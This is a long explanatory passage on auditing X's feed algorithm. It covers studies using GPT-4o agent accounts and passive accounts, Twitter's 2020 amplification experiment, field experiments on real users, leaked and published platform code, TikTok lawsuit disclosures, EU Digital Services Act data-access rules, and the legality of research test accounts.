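When two people of different ages receive different feeds, the cause may be their ages or what they click on. Most audits can't separate the two, because studies of real users compare people who differ in both, and researchers who run puppets usually write a different script for each type of user. In their audit of X, formerly Twitter, Morosini and colleagues used AI agents to keep behaviour the same while profiles varied. They gave a group of accounts the same instructions for responding to posts, then changed the age, gender or location that X could see.

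### One policy, two profiles

Suppose an auditor knew what share of the feed would be political for four kinds of account. The numbers are invented.

| | Declared age 25 | Declared age 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Skips political posts | 20% | 23% |
| Opens political posts | 40% | 43% |

An audit that compares a 25-year-old who skips political content with a 65-year-old who opens it finds a 23-point difference. Comparing the two ages within either row shows that declared age accounts for only three of those points.

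Morosini and colleagues call the rule by which an account responds to posts its policy, π. For an outcome Y, such as the political share of the feed, and two values of a signal, s₀ and s₁, they want to estimate

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where E is the expected value, or the average over many accounts. This is the comparison within a row. An audit that gives each profile its own policy estimates E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀] instead, which is the 23 points.

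Agents with the same policy can still click differently, because X may show them different posts. If X shows the older account slightly more politics, an agent that opens political posts will open more of them, and X may respond by showing even more. Δ includes this feedback because it measures the effect of age on the feed over the whole experiment. The auditor in the Instagram test proposed at the start wanted to control the taps and couldn't, whereas here the auditor randomises the profile and lets the taps vary with the feed.

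### Fourteen personas

The researchers built 14 personas from US census data and the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters. One was a Black woman aged 18 to 29 in Tennessee, with a bachelor's degree and the political type "Outsider Left", which Pew describes as liberal but not fond of the Democratic Party. They planned 80 accounts for her and assigned them at random to four groups of 20. The baseline group had a profile that matched the persona. The researchers changed one detail in each of the other groups, giving one a birth date that made her over 65, another a man's name, and the third an internet address in Arizona. All 80 accounts used the same prompt, so those with a man's name still ran on instructions to act as a young woman from Tennessee.

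The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. OpenAI's GPT-4o first chose from a page of X's suggestions whom each account would follow. Each account then had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each. Four were on the For You feed, which X ranks by algorithm and which includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. The other four were on the Following feed, which at the time showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. For every post, GPT-4o read the text, the author's name and the number of likes, reposts and replies, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

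The plan called for 1,120 accounts, but many failed X's verification at sign-up. The 826 that ran recorded more than 200,000 posts. Morosini and colleagues argue that the missing accounts can't bias the comparison, since accounts in the same group are interchangeable. Those accounts follow the same policy but have different names, birth dates and internet addresses, and X may have rejected accounts with certain details more often. Of the 280 accounts planned for each condition, 219 ran in the baseline and 191 in the location group.

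### More toxic and right-leaning posts

To compare the two feeds, the researchers adapted the amplification ratio, which Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. For a given type of content it is

A = (share of For You posts ÷ share of Following posts − 1) × 100%

Political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed and about 43.4% of the For You feed, a ratio of 14.2%. A ratio of zero means a type of post is equally common in both feeds. An AI model labelled posts as political, left-leaning, right-leaning or polarising, and a separate classifier labelled the toxic ones. "High-reach" posts came from authors with more followers than the sample median.

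| Content | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| High-reach | 64.5% | +3.4% | −11.0% | +38.4% |

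Four of these ratios do not differ significantly from zero: those for left-leaning and high-reach posts for all accounts, left-leaning posts for left-leaning personas, and toxic posts for right-leaning personas.

The ratio makes small changes in rare content look large. Toxic posts rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, or one extra toxic post in every 65 posts. The ratio for political posts was much smaller, but their share of the feed rose by more than five percentage points.

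Right-leaning posts gained about as much with left-leaning personas as with right-leaning ones. Morosini and colleagues take this as a sign that X's recommendations tilt right in general, rather than that X shows people posts they agree with. This comparison uses only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, so one unusual persona could change a figure substantially.

### Two pools of posts

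The For You feed can draw on all of X, while the Following feed is limited to the accounts a user follows, so a difference between them may not be an effect of ranking. Suppose 10% of the posts from the accounts someone follows are right-leaning, compared with 20% of posts on X as a whole. If half of the For You feed came from followed accounts and half from a random draw of everything else, 15% of it would be right-leaning. The amplification ratio would be +50%, although nothing in the system favoured the right. X may well have had an unusually large supply of right-leaning posts in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. Morosini and colleagues state that their ratio measures the whole change from switching feeds and does not isolate ranking.

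X also influenced the Following feed, because the agents had picked their accounts from X's own suggestions. They followed only 13 more during the experiment. Right-leaning posts were more than twice as common in these feeds as left-leaning ones, even though most of the personas leaned left. If X's suggestions favoured the right, the Following baseline already includes some of the tilt, so the ratio understates it.

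### Age, gender and location

To test the profile signals, the researchers used a difference instead of a ratio, since an account often saw no toxic posts in its Following feed on a given day and nobody can divide by zero. They called it the algorithmic lift:

lift = share of For You posts − share of Following posts

They first estimated the average effect of each signal across all 14 personas. With three signals and six types of content, this gave 18 effects, of which two had p-values below 0.05. An older age raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban state lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 tests, and neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Gender had no significant effect on any type of content.

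These null results are not very precise. The 95% interval for the effect of a male name on political posts runs from −1.45 to 3.25 points. The gap between the two feeds in political posts was only about five points, so a fairly large effect of gender could have gone undetected.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If an older age added two points of political content for one persona and removed two for another, the average would be zero. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated each effect separately for each persona, which gave 252 estimates. Twenty-six had p-values below 0.05, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Since perhaps half of those 26 are false positives, they relied on a joint F-test, which tests whether the 42 effects on one type of content are, taken together, further from zero than chance would explain. The test was significant for all six types, with p-values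 from below 0.001 for left-leaning posts to 0.022 for polarising ones.

This is reasonable evidence that X responds to profiles in ways that vary with the user, but the result depends on a good estimate of the noise. Each group had about 15 working accounts, and with groups that small the usual formulas tend to underestimate noise, which makes the F-test reject the null hypothesis too often. A permutation test like the one Tschantz and colleagues used on Google's ads, with the four conditions shuffled within each persona, would avoid this problem.

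The experiment also seems to include an accidental placebo, because one persona's location was changed from California to California. The researchers set locations by state, so X probably received the same information for that group as for its baseline. Any apparent effect of location there would show how large the noise can get.

Another difficulty is that a profile detail could change what the accounts saw without changing the lift. For example, if X responded to an older birth date by suggesting more conservative accounts at sign-up, both feeds would tilt to the right and the lift might not change. Comparing the For You feeds directly across profiles would catch this, and the researchers have the data to do that.

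### Did X register the signals?

Each account declared a user age at registration. X never asked for gender or location, so the researchers had to assume that it would infer them from the display name and IP address, which they acknowledge they couldn't verify. The null result for gender might mean that X doesn't use gender to rank posts, that it uses gender in ways these six types of content don't capture, or that it didn't infer gender from the display name.

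The assumption about location has some support. On its help page *How to access your X data*, X says it shows users the approximate location of the internet address they logged in from, so it does convert addresses into locations. We don't know whether the recommender uses these locations. X also lists location and inferences about users among the data it uses to personalise advertising, but advertising is a separate system.

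It is more doubtful whether the experiment varied gender. X assigns a gender to users who haven't specified one, "based on your profile and activity", according to a notice quoted in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña et al., 2025). All the accounts of a persona had the same policy and therefore similar activity. If X gave activity more weight than names, it may have assigned the same gender to the "male" and "female" accounts.

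An auditor could check whether the change of name had worked by looking up the assigned gender for every account, much as the data request to TikTok revealed that likes had gone missing. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues describe how the desktop site shows the assigned gender in the account settings, behind five steps and a password. The check still wouldn't prove that the recommender uses the gender in the settings.

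GPT-4o generated the names from a description of each persona, so the male and female names may also differ in the age or background they suggest, a problem also found in résumé studies.

### When the model's biases cancel out

GPT-4o may respond to posts quite differently from a real young woman from Tennessee. Morosini and colleagues argue that this matters little for the profile tests, because every account with a given persona has the same bias, and an additive bias disappears when one group's result is subtracted from another's. In the invented example, suppose the model engages too much with political posts, and this raises the political share by ten points whatever the declared age. The top row becomes 30% and 33%, and the difference is still three points.

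The bias doesn't cancel if it changes how X responds to the signal. Perhaps X gives more weight to age when a user shows a lot of interest in politics. If the agent shows more interest than the real person would, that might turn 20% and 23% into 30% and 38%, and the auditor would report an effect of eight points when the real person would experience three. The study's results make this kind of interaction effect a serious possibility. If the effect of a signal varies between personas, one likely reason is that the personas behave differently, and an agent that behaves unlike the person it represents would then produce the wrong effect.

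The researchers reply that their method requires only a fixed policy and behaviour realistic enough to trigger personalisation, not faithful imitations of people. This is enough to show that X responds to a signal for some kind of user, but not how strongly it responds for real users.

The agents interacted with posts unusually often. The prompt instructed them to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts, to give X data to learn from, but they did so for about 63% of posts. GPT-4o received each post in a separate request, with no memory of the previous ones, so it could not track whether it had ignored the last four. It liked 6% of posts and read the replies to 57%, a higher share than most people would read.

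There is no reason to expect the bias to cancel in the amplification ratio, because the model's clicking habits can change the For You feed but can't reorder the chronological one. If the left-leaning agents often opened the replies to hostile right-wing posts to see what people were saying, X could easily have treated that as interest and shown them more. This might explain part of the 80% rise in toxic posts for left-leaning personas. The researchers logged every action, so they could test this by comparing how often left- and right-leaning agents opened toxic posts.

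However, it does not explain the general tilt to the right well. On each account's first day, when X had little behaviour to learn from, the ratio for right-leaning posts was already 29.8%, higher than the 23.3% for the whole period. The ratio for left-leaning posts started at −21.7% and later rose.

### Accounts that only watch

An auditor can avoid the biases of a model by having the accounts do nothing. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts on X from early October to mid-November 2024 and collected 9.79 million posts from their For You feeds. Unlike the scripted viewers in the YouTube audits, these accounts never clicked on anything and differed mainly in whom they followed. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and Democratic politicians, 30 followed right-leaning outlets and Republican politicians, 30 followed a balanced mix, and 30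 followed nobody.

The accounts that followed nobody provide the clearest evidence. Among the 20 authors X showed them most, right-leaning ones received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. This agrees with the AI agents' first-day result, and a model's clicking habits cannot have caused it. Each account had to choose at least three interests at sign-up, which a program picked at random.

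For the partisan accounts, Ye and colleagues looked at posts from authors the accounts did not follow. These have no chronological baseline, so the researchers used the balanced accounts instead. They measured how often an author appeared per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top, and calculated

a = ((E_partisan + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1) × 100%

The added 1s prevent division by zero but also shrink the result. An author who scores 2 with left-leaning accounts and 1 with balanced accounts gets a ratio of 50%, not 100%.

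By this measure, accounts on each side saw more of the authors they would agree with and fewer of their opponents. Morosini and colleagues found that X amplified right-leaning posts even for left-leaning personas. The two findings can both be true of the same feed, though they seem to contradict each other, because a claim that an algorithm "amplifies" something depends on what the researchers compared it with. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 10% of a left-leaning account's For You feed, 8% of its Following feed and 25% of a balanced account's For You feed. The left-leaning account's For You feed then has a 25% higher share of right-leaning posts than its Following feed, but a 60% lower share than the balanced account's For You feed.

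### Twitter's own experiment

The amplification ratio came from an experiment that only Twitter could run. When Twitter began ranking the home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological one. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, compared this group (nearly two million active accounts a day) with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. Their ratio compares two groups of people, while in the 2024 audit every account had both feeds.

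"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" covers tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Canada, it increased reach by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the seventh country, the difference between the parties was not significant.

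When they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, the link with party disappeared. This is possible because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 100 users on chronological timelines and 200 on ranked ones, so each politician's reach doubles. If they reach the same people on chronological timelines and entirely different people on ranked ones, the party's reach rises from 100 to 400. If the overlap is the other way round, the party's reach stays at 200.

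The results for American news sources depended on which company's media bias ratings were used to classify them. With AllSides ratings, the partisan right gained slightly more than the partisan left. With Ad Fontes ratings, the main finding was that the partisan left gained less than most other groups.

The ranked timeline may have affected even the two million randomly chosen users in the control group, because they saw tweets that their friends had shared, possibly after finding them there. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the two groups more alike, so their figures were probably too low. Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

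### Why the right gains

The tilt appeared in 2020, under the company's previous management, and again in 2024, under Elon Musk. Neither study shows that the algorithm takes an author's politics into account. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* offers another explanation, using February 2023 feeds from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). That earlier study collected the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred real users at the same moments and found that ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. In a politically balanced sample of 376 of these users, *Rabble-Rousers* found Musk in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones.

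Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility in the ranked feeds, but the advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it had a verification badge, and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. Right-leaning accounts may therefore have gained because the algorithm promoted provocative posts and accounts close to Musk. This was not an experiment, so other differences between the accounts could still matter. Even if the explanation is correct, users still saw more right-leaning posts. X's published code can't settle the question, because Bekavac and Mayer found that ranking is among the parts outsiders can inspect least.

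### Real people, real feeds

The best check on the AI agents is an experiment on people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to either the For You or the Following feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people finished, and a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred of them.

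Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts 3.1% more common. In the AI agents' results a year later, conservative posts were 23.3% more common and liberal posts 6.1% less common, though the liberal figure was not significantly different from zero. Given the different years and labelling methods, the two sets of results are close on the overall tilt towards conservative posts.

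The two studies agree less about the political makeup of chronological feeds. In real users' feeds, 32.0% of posts were liberal and 14.6% conservative, compared with 6.5% and 14.9% in the agents' feeds. The agent study's stricter labels, which required a post to endorse a position explicitly, probably account for some of this difference, but they don't obviously explain why conservative posts outnumbered liberal ones only in the agents' feeds. Real users had built up the lists of accounts they followed over years, while the agents had picked theirs from a page of suggestions.

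The studies also differ in the effects they found on each party's supporters. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one, a relative increase of 72%. Among Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, or about 3%. The agent study found nearly equal increases for both sides, but the comparison is rough because that study measured right-leaning posts as a share of all posts, not just political ones.

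An experiment on people can also measure how a feed affects its readers. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties did not change. Among users who had been on the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on their views.

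Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default.

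If the explanation is right, the amplification ratio has a weakness. The For You feed gradually changes whom people follow, so the Following feed comes to resemble it and the ratio falls, even as the algorithm's influence grows. The agents could hardly have shown this effect, because between them they followed 13 new accounts in 24 days.

Other researchers change the feed themselves. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), more than 17,000 users of Facebook, X and Reddit installed a browser extension that could reorder, add or remove posts, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five alternative algorithms or a control group. The control group's posts passed through the same server unchanged, so that any delay would affect everyone. This design tests how a different algorithm would affect people, but it doesn't reveal how X's own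 algorithm works.

An exact repeat of the 2024 agent experiment may no longer be possible. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 report that X now ranks the Following feed by algorithm as well. Dividing one feed by the other would then compare two ranked feeds, and a ratio near zero could mean that both tilt the same way. An auditor could rebuild the old baseline by collecting recent posts from every account an agent follows and sorting them by time.

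## What platforms disclose: published code, leaked documents and data access by law

The auditors of X could not tell whether X's recommender used users' guessed gender or location, although X's engineers could have checked. Since 2023, outsiders have learned more about the inputs of X, Google and TikTok from the companies' own code and documents. The companies published some of these, some leaked, and some came out in court. European law now also requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data.

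### The code that Twitter published in 2023

On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter published much of the code behind its For You feed. Its engineers said that the system first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network then used thousands of inputs to estimate how likely the user was to respond to each post in ten different ways. Notes published with the code gave the weight of each type of response. The table shows seven of these weights as of April 2023.

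| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Liking the post | 0.5 |
| Reposting it | 1 |
| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 10 |
| Replying | 13.5 |
| Replying, with the author then engaging with the reply | 75 |
| Asking for fewer such posts, or muting or blocking the author | −74 |
| Reporting the post | −369 |

The system multiplied each probability p by its weight w and added up the results:

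score = Σ w × p

If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it, these add 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 to the post's score. A 0.1% chance that the user reports the post subtracts 0.369, about twice as much.

These weights apply to predictions, so although a reply has 27 times the weight of a like, a post with one reply doesn't necessarily rank as high as a post with 27 likes. Past likes and replies affect the score only through the network's predictions. Twitter did not publish the network's trained parameters or the data it learned from. Two networks with identical code can treat the same user in opposite ways if they have learned from different data, so an outsider could see that the network received a particular input, but not whether that input raised or lowered a post's score.

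Twitter also held back its advertising code and some of the code it used against abuse and manipulation. It said it did this to protect users' safety and privacy and to protect the platform from bad actors.

Readers of the code soon found labels that marked whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat, a Republican or a "power user". Twitter's engineers said the labels were used only to measure how changes to the system affected each group, and the company deleted them. A black-box audit would never have found a label that had no effect on the feed. But readers couldn't tell from the code why ranked feeds collected in February 2023 had amplified Musk's account more than any other, because the code showed the system as Twitter presented it at the end of March.

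The AI agents that audited X in 2024 opened the replies to 57% of posts, which might have led X to show left-leaning agents more hostile posts. Under X's 2023 weights, a visit to a conversation counted 20 times as much as a like, but only if it lasted at least two minutes. An agent could have made at most five such visits in a ten-minute session, so most of its visits probably didn't get this extra weight. This makes the agents' reading habits a slightly less likely explanation for the hostile posts, if X was still using similar weights 19 months later.

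### X's release in January 2026

In January 2026 X published the code of a replacement system built around a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. X stated in its notes that its engineers had removed every hand-designed input, so the network relied mainly on a user's history of engagement. The system still predicted many user responses and combined them in a weighted sum, but this time X also withheld those weights.

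The new list of inputs is shorter and less informative, since "engagement history" can cover almost anything a person does on X. But if the list is complete, changing an account's display name while keeping its history the same should not affect how X ranks posts for it. An auditor could check this by repeating the experiment with AI agents, although X might still use profile details when it gathers or filters candidate posts.

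Outsiders can't use the 2026 code to confirm or correct the results from 2024, because X has replaced the system that produced them. They also can't verify that X runs the code it published.

Full access to a platform's code would still leave much to find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) notes that even individual engineers at large companies rarely understand how every part of the platform works.

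### The Google Search leak of 2024

In March 2024 an automated program at Google copied internal documentation to a public page on GitHub. Google removed it in May, but a copy was already on another website. The documentation ran to more than 2,500 pages and listed 14,014 attributes, pieces of information that Google's systems can store about a page, a website or a search. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against conclusions based on "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information".

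Several attributes seemed to conflict with what Google's representatives had said in public.

| Attribute or reference | Earlier public position | Evidence of use in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| "goodClicks" and "badClicks" | Denied or played down the use of clicks | A Google vice-president's testimony |
| "ChromeInTotal" | Denied using data from the Chrome browser | None beyond the name |
| "siteAuthority" | Denied having such a score | None beyond the name |
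| "hostAge" and a "sandbox" for new content | Denied holding back new websites | The name and a brief reference |

A list like this can contradict a denial that Google has certain data, but not a denial that it uses the data in ranking. The "siteAuthority" entry is therefore stronger evidence against Google's denials than the Chrome entry. The documents didn't include the code that turns attributes into a ranking or show which attributes were still in use. They also covered YouTube, Google Books and the company's voice assistant, so an attribute might have nothing to do with web search.

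Suppose Google ranked pages on only two attributes, clicks and the age of the website. The numbers below are invented.

| | Clicks | Age of website |
|---|---|---|
| Page A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Page B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If clicks have a weight of 1 and age a weight of 0, page A ranks first, with a score of 0.9 to page B's 0.4. If the weights are reversed, page B ranks first, with 0.8 to page A's 0.2. Both systems would have the same documentation, although in each of them one of the two listed attributes would have no effect.

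The list is more useful as a source of hypotheses. To test "hostAge", an auditor could randomly assign similar pages to old and new websites, publish them, and compare their ranks. Testing all 14,014 attributes at the usual 5% significance threshold would be a mistake, because about 700 would appear to matter by chance even if none did.

The evidence is better for clicks. Pandu Nayak, a vice-president at Google, testified in the US antitrust case that a system called NavBoost had used click data since about 2005. Google was therefore using clicks when the Northeastern team's accounts clicked on a favourite news site for 30 days without the site rising in their results.

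The two findings are compatible because the audit tested whether an account's own clicks changed its own results, while NavBoost pools the clicks of many users. Pooled clicks affect a test account and its control equally, so their effect cancels out when an auditor compares the two. The leak and the testimony show how narrow the audit's null result was. To detect the effect of pooled clicks, an auditor would have to make thousands of accounts click on the same result, which would manipulate what everyone else sees.

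### Experiments revealed in court

Auditors rarely learn what a platform's A/B tests change. In October 2026 a judge unsealed parts of New York's lawsuit against TikTok that describe some of the company's tests. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), TikTok began a test in 2021 to see whether a new safety feature reduced the time people spent on the app. The company withheld the feature from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, including a teenager who died by suicide.

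TikTok confirmed in a court filing that it runs tests in which some users keep "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

An auditor in the United States could not have known which version a test account had received. If TikTok assigned accounts independently, the probability that a test account and its control received different versions was

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

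In nearly one in five pairs, the auditor could have mistaken the safety feature's effect for that of the input being tested. Random assignment with many accounts prevents this mistake, but the average can still mislead. If the feature halved the number of disturbing videos for the 90% of users who had it, an audit would find an average reduction of 45%, even though those users saw a 50% reduction and the rest saw none.

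Aarne suspected that the *Wall Street Journal*'s test failed in Finland because TikTok had changed its recommender. That explanation is more plausible given that TikTok meant the feature to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, although the experiment covered only American users. In the United States, an auditor repeating the test with one account might have got either the newspaper's result or Aarne's, depending on the account's experimental group.

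Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, describes a second set of tests, from 2023. TikTok offers a tool called "Algo Refresh" that is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. New York alleges in its lawsuit that thousands of people who turned it on got a version that did nothing, so that TikTok could compare how long they stayed and how much advertising revenue they produced. A product manager had objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied the allegations.

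If the allegation is true, an auditor whose account was in the placebo group would have pressed the button, seen no change and reported that the tool didn't work. Checking TikTok's records of the account had exposed the missing likes and follows, but it might not have helped here, because the records could have shown that the account used the tool.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Leaks and lawsuits happen irregularly and may not reveal what auditors need. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead makes disclosure a continuing legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, extended them to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide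 annual turnover.

Under Article 27, a platform must state the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, in plain language. The statement must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but it need not give numbers or list every input. An auditor can use the statement to confirm that an input exists, but an input's absence from it proves little, since the company may not consider that input a main parameter.

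Article 38 may help auditors more, because it requires the largest services to offer a version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. An auditor can give two accounts the same history, switch profiling off in one, and compare their feeds. Some of the difference may arise because the two versions draw on different pools of posts, as with X's chronological feed.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The auditors can access internal data and question staff, so they can learn things that no test account would reveal. But they judge whether the platform complies with the law, so it can receive a favourable opinion on Article 27 for describing its recommender adequately even if the public still does not know how the recommender works. The platform can also remove confidential information from the published report.

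Some reports that platforms write about themselves are harder to obtain. The European Commission declined to consider releasing X's report on the risks of its service, relying on a general presumption against disclosing such documents. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, disagreed with that presumption but could not force the Commission to change its decision.

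### What a vetted researcher can request

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. One covers public data, meaning anything visible on the platform, such as the number of likes on a post (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). The other covers internal data and is open only to vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved. For Google, Meta, TikTok and X, this is the Irish regulator, because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

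To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their project must study either "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, or what platforms do to reduce those risks.

Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. They give examples of what researchers may ask for, and several would fill gaps in the audits:

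- **What individual users saw and how they responded.** These records would include the recommendations that people ignored, which the browsing data in the YouTube studies left out.
- **The data used to personalise recommendations.** A researcher could check which gender or location a platform had assigned to an account, instead of assuming that it had understood the account's name or internet address.
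- **The results of A/B tests.** TikTok's experiment on 10% of its users became public through a leak and a lawsuit. Under these rules, a researcher could request the results of similar tests in Europe.

The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would endanger the security of its service or expose trade secrets, but it must then suggest an alternative. Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold, but a researcher is unlikely to request an input that the overview leaves out.

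Internal records don't replace experiments, because they have the same confounders as other data from real users. The results of the platform's own randomised tests would avoid that problem.

### Access and enforcement in late 2026

In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, partly over researchers' access to data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviewing applications and blocked independent access to public data. The decision established that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading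 of "systemic risk", which should make more projects eligible.

The Commission accepted X's plan to comply in July 2026. X must process applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping it, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make these changes and must then commission an independent audit of them. A board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit. X is trying to overturn the fine with the support of the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

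The cases against TikTok and Meta are at an earlier stage. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated on 24 July 2026, shows no fine against either company. In November the Commission accepted commitments from Meta, but these concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Its latest finding against Meta, on 3 December, is about scam advertisements.

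Researchers therefore have a right to data, but they can't yet rely on it. The disputes so far have mostly been about public data, which shows posts and the responses to them but not what the recommender showed to whom. Access to non-public data would matter most for audits of recommenders, but it is newer and less tested.

The Commission can investigate more deeply than researchers can. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

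The Commission found that refreshing TikTok's feed helps only briefly and that the "Not Interested" button stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the button worked well, but they tested it only on the next 200 videos, so the two findings could both be right. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply, but outside researchers can't repeat the tests because the Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

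### Why companies keep their inputs secret

Platforms give the same reason for their own secrecy. Google responded to the leak by saying that it shares a great deal about how search works while protecting its results from manipulation. The concern is genuine, because spammers who know that a certain kind of link raises a page's rank will make more of those links. But it applies much less to facts about the user. Knowing that a recommender responds to declared age doesn't obviously help a spammer, who can't change the ages of the people watching.

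Privacy is a good reason not to publish a recommender's training data, which records what millions of people read and clicked on. It is a weaker reason to deny access to researchers who can work with the data in a secure system, or to withhold A/B test results, which can be reported as averages.

Trade secrets are the hardest case for disclosure. A competitor could benefit from a trained model or a full set of weights, and a company that had to publish them would have less reason to improve them. But a researcher who wants to know whether gender affects which job ads people see needs only the size of that effect. The company could measure the effect under a regulator's supervision and publish the result without revealing the model.

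### Are test accounts legal?

Even with these disclosures, auditors still need test accounts for much of their work, and most platforms' terms of service ban fake accounts. In 2016 a group that included Sandvig and two researchers from the 2012 Google audit sued the US government. They wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test for discrimination, and feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms of service was not a crime under that law. It dismissed the case because this meant the researchers' plans were not criminal. The US Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but did not decide whether a contract alone can put information off limits.

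These decisions concern criminal law, so a platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal court in California found that hiQ, a data company, had broken its agreement with LinkedIn by scraping profiles and using fake accounts. LinkedIn's terms made no exception for researchers.

The Commission's decision against X goes further than the American cases because it limits what a platform can put in its contracts. It protects the scraping of public data, but a For You feed is visible only to the account that receives it, and X has published no commitment about fake accounts.

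Krafft, Hauer and Zweig argue in *Why do we need to be bots?* that some questions can't be answered without bots. Followers of RNF, a regional German television station, complained that Facebook showed them mostly the station's crime stories. RNF gave the researchers full access to its Facebook page, but the statistics there were too general to show which follower had received which story. Facebook did not answer their request for better access. The researchers decided not to ask followers to share their feeds, because this would also have exposed private posts by the followers' friends.

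They therefore set up 30 fake accounts in the same way, each following only RNF. After three days, no two accounts were receiving the same selection of posts. Facebook began to ban the accounts on the fourth day because the team couldn't provide telephone numbers, and by the tenth day none were left. The team had found a high noise floor but had no time to test anything.

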